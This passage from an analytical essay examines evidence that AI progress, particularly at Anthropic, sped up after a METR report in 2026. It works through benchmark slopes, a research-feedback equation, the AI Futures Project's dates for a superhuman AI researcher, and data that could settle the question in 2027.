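A doubling is hard to see from released models alone. Zvi notes that a single step at Mythos, with an unchanged pace otherwise, could explain Anthropic's public record, but that the additional internal models rule this out.

Epoch's index of the best public models gives a more definite test. Between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the record score rose to 162.5, at about 17 points a year, or 1.1 times Epoch's earlier slope. At twice the earlier slope, it would have reached about 170. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points, so the slope could just about have risen to 1.5 times its earlier value, but it could not have doubled.

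Time horizons agree with this. At 29 points a year, they would double about every two months, not every 3.6 months as Faisal reports.

One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without moving the frontier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to this. But catching up can explain only part of the gap. If Anthropic had gained 29 points a year from October 2025 and reached 162.5 in June 2026, it would have started at about 142 or 143, nearly 9 points behind the industry's line, which is more than half a year's progress. This comparison is rough because the AECI and the ECI are different scales.

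Timing may explain the rest. Anthropic finished training three of the internal models in METR's data after Claude Fable 5 came out: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If most of the extra progress came from these models, public scores could not have shown it in June. The acceleration would also be more recent than it would be under a single change in October 2025, which would favour a slope that is still rising. However, nobody outside Anthropic and METR has been able to test these models.

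When a company with a steeper trend overtakes the others, the industry's frontier rises faster even if no company has accelerated. Todd found the same effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. This kind of acceleration stops once the faster-growing company dominates.

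### How strong the feedback would have to be

Todd's revenue example shows acceleration without any feedback, and feedback does not always produce runaway acceleration. In a July 2026 item in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper that models whether feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. Adding AI's contribution to Whitfill and colleagues' equation for software progress helps show what self-sustaining feedback requires.

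If A is the factor by which AI multiplies research output, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to

A × X^λ / S^β,

with X, λ and β as before. On the old steady trend, A was about 1 and the growth of X^λ just offset the growth of S^β.

If AI doubles research output once and then contributes nothing further, the pace of software progress doubles at first. It then falls back, because researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast while experimental compute grows no faster than before. If software efficiency originally improved sixfold a year and β is 0.5, the pace drops from 2 times the old rate to about 1.5 times after six months, 1.3 after a year and 1.1 after two years. Software stays ahead of where it would have been, but it ends up improving at the old rate.

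In this equation, then, a single step in AI's usefulness does not produce a steady, faster line. To keep the faster pace, AI's contribution has to go on growing. Suppose that A rises with S^φ, so φ measures the strength of the feedback. If φ is smaller than β, software progress eventually settles at

1 / (1 − φ/β)

times its old pace. If φ is equal to β or larger, it never settles. The table shows the result for different strengths, assuming again that software accounted for half of past progress and that compute growth does not change.

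| Feedback relative to difficulty (φ/β) | Eventual pace of software | Eventual overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.65 | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| 0.8 | 5× | 3× |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

A loop of moderate strength can therefore end in a steady line with about twice the old slope, as a forecaster who expects a single step would also predict. We can't tell from METR's ratio alone whether Anthropic is near such a steady slope or still accelerating toward a steeper one.

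With the same values as before, feedback of strength 0.65 would bring the overall pace to only 1.3 after one year and would take several years to bring it close to 1.9. For feedback alone to bring the pace to 1.7 within a year, φ/β has to be about 1, the point at which acceleration sustains itself. So if METR is right about both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, either the feedback loop is already strong or AI agents became useful to researchers rather suddenly. A sudden gain would partly fade unless the agents kept improving. These figures depend on β, which nobody has measured well, and a higher β would make a moderate loop reach its plateau sooner.

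METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments that would weaken the loop, and found no sign of significant ones in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it got more information. It also learned that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

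### Forecasts from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within five days of METR's report. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They had also begun to replace time horizons with estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, partly because people disagreed so much about the parameter d. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This is roughly a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the best human researchers without AI.

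By 10 November, all the forecasters on the team thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's report the largest single reason. They estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to turn this into a date.

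| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace continues with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Recent trend in the share of research that AI does continues | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity | Gain from AI grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Research gain per ECI point | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
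| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Software progress accelerates without more compute | Some time in 2027 |
| Full AI Futures Model | Automation feeds back into progress, 1.7× pace in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The forecast date of the first milestone depends surprisingly little on whether progress accelerates further. A straight line at the recent pace gives July or September 2027, and the full model with feedback gives February 2027, five to seven months earlier. The forecasts differ far more about what happens next, because only the model with feedback predicts much faster progress once AI does the research. The team gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

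The forecast from the straight line depends mostly on where the line starts. In the median run of the full model, AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, already matched a typical human researcher's in September 2026. METR's interviews suggest that AI's taste is less advanced than that, and OpenAI's staff said that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind its newest models. If AI's taste is lower than in the model, every forecast date moves later, with or without a feedback loop.

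The February date is also weak because it relies on extreme runs of the model, in which AI is unusually good at research from the start. Lifland and colleagues got the date by running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 by November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version, a pace that high had less than a 4% chance.

A forecaster who sees an unlikely result should also consider that the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone was initially 90% sure that the model was sound, and METR's result had a 4% chance under the model. The remaining 10% went to explanations outside the model, such as a distorted index or a company catching up, under which the result had a 30% chance. The odds of the model being sound against the outside explanations are then 0.036 to 0.030, which puts the outside explanations at 45%. Keeping only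 the model runs that match the result leaves those explanations out. Lifland and colleagues did look for reasons why their model had failed, but reached no firm conclusion.

They also tried a second condition, that AI had raised the pace to 1.2 in May 2026. This slowed the forecast, because it implied slower growth than most of the runs they had kept. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the recent history of the speed-up, and there are almost no direct measurements of that history.

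Other forecasters' reactions varied more. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless developers had taken steps to slow down. He thinks people who changed their forecasts a lot had ignored earlier statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. But some well-informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

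### Data that could separate the readings in 2027

A longer record of AECI scores would be the most direct test. If Anthropic starts at a pace of 29 points a year and that pace changes by a fixed percentage with every 10 points gained, then each 10-point gain takes less time than the last when the percentage is positive, as each time-horizon doubling does when d is below 1.

| Change in pace for every 10 points gained | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
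|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 13 points | 25 points | 45 points |
| None | 14 points | 29 points | 58 points |
| 10% faster | 16 points | 34 points | 84 points |
| 20% faster | 17 points | 41 points | no limit |

Scores on Epoch's index are uncertain by about 3 points, so six months of data will not distinguish these cases. A year of data should distinguish a strong loop from a steady line, and might just distinguish a weak one. Forecasters could therefore have a useful answer from AECI scores by the end of 2027, provided the newest models do not saturate the benchmarks first.

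Once Anthropic releases its internal models, Epoch's scores for them will show whether the acceleration appears on an outside index. Forecasters will have to date all models the same way. If they date public models by release but internal ones by the end of training, the latest part of the line will look too steep. For instance, if a gain of 29 points took 14 months instead of 12, the pace would be about 25 points a year rather than 29.

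If the acceleration comes from a loop that works through AI-assisted research, it should also appear at OpenAI and Google, whose researchers use similar agents, whereas catching up would affect only Anthropic. One comparison is OpenAI's published losses for its base models, which Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI proposed as a measure of progress that could help with pacing the frontier. Loss that keeps falling along its new, steeper line in 2027 would favour a single step at OpenAI, while another increase in slope would favour a loop.

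Public records of discoveries may provide evidence from outside benchmarks. In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discoveries. These records do not depend on how an index spaces its points, but the number of discoveries also rises when more people use AI to look for them.

Anthropic could settle some of the dispute. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks of METR's report, including how that pace compares with the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration." A breakdown of progress into compute, data, staff and AI assistance would be especially useful, because if there is a feedback loop, AI's contribution should keep growing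 while the others do not.

A deliberate slowdown would complicate all these tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to improve their models more slowly, and the AI Futures forecasts assume that developers will not slow down much. If scores flatten in 2027 after developers have held back training runs or restricted how their researchers use AI, the flattening would be weak evidence of how strong the loop would otherwise have been.
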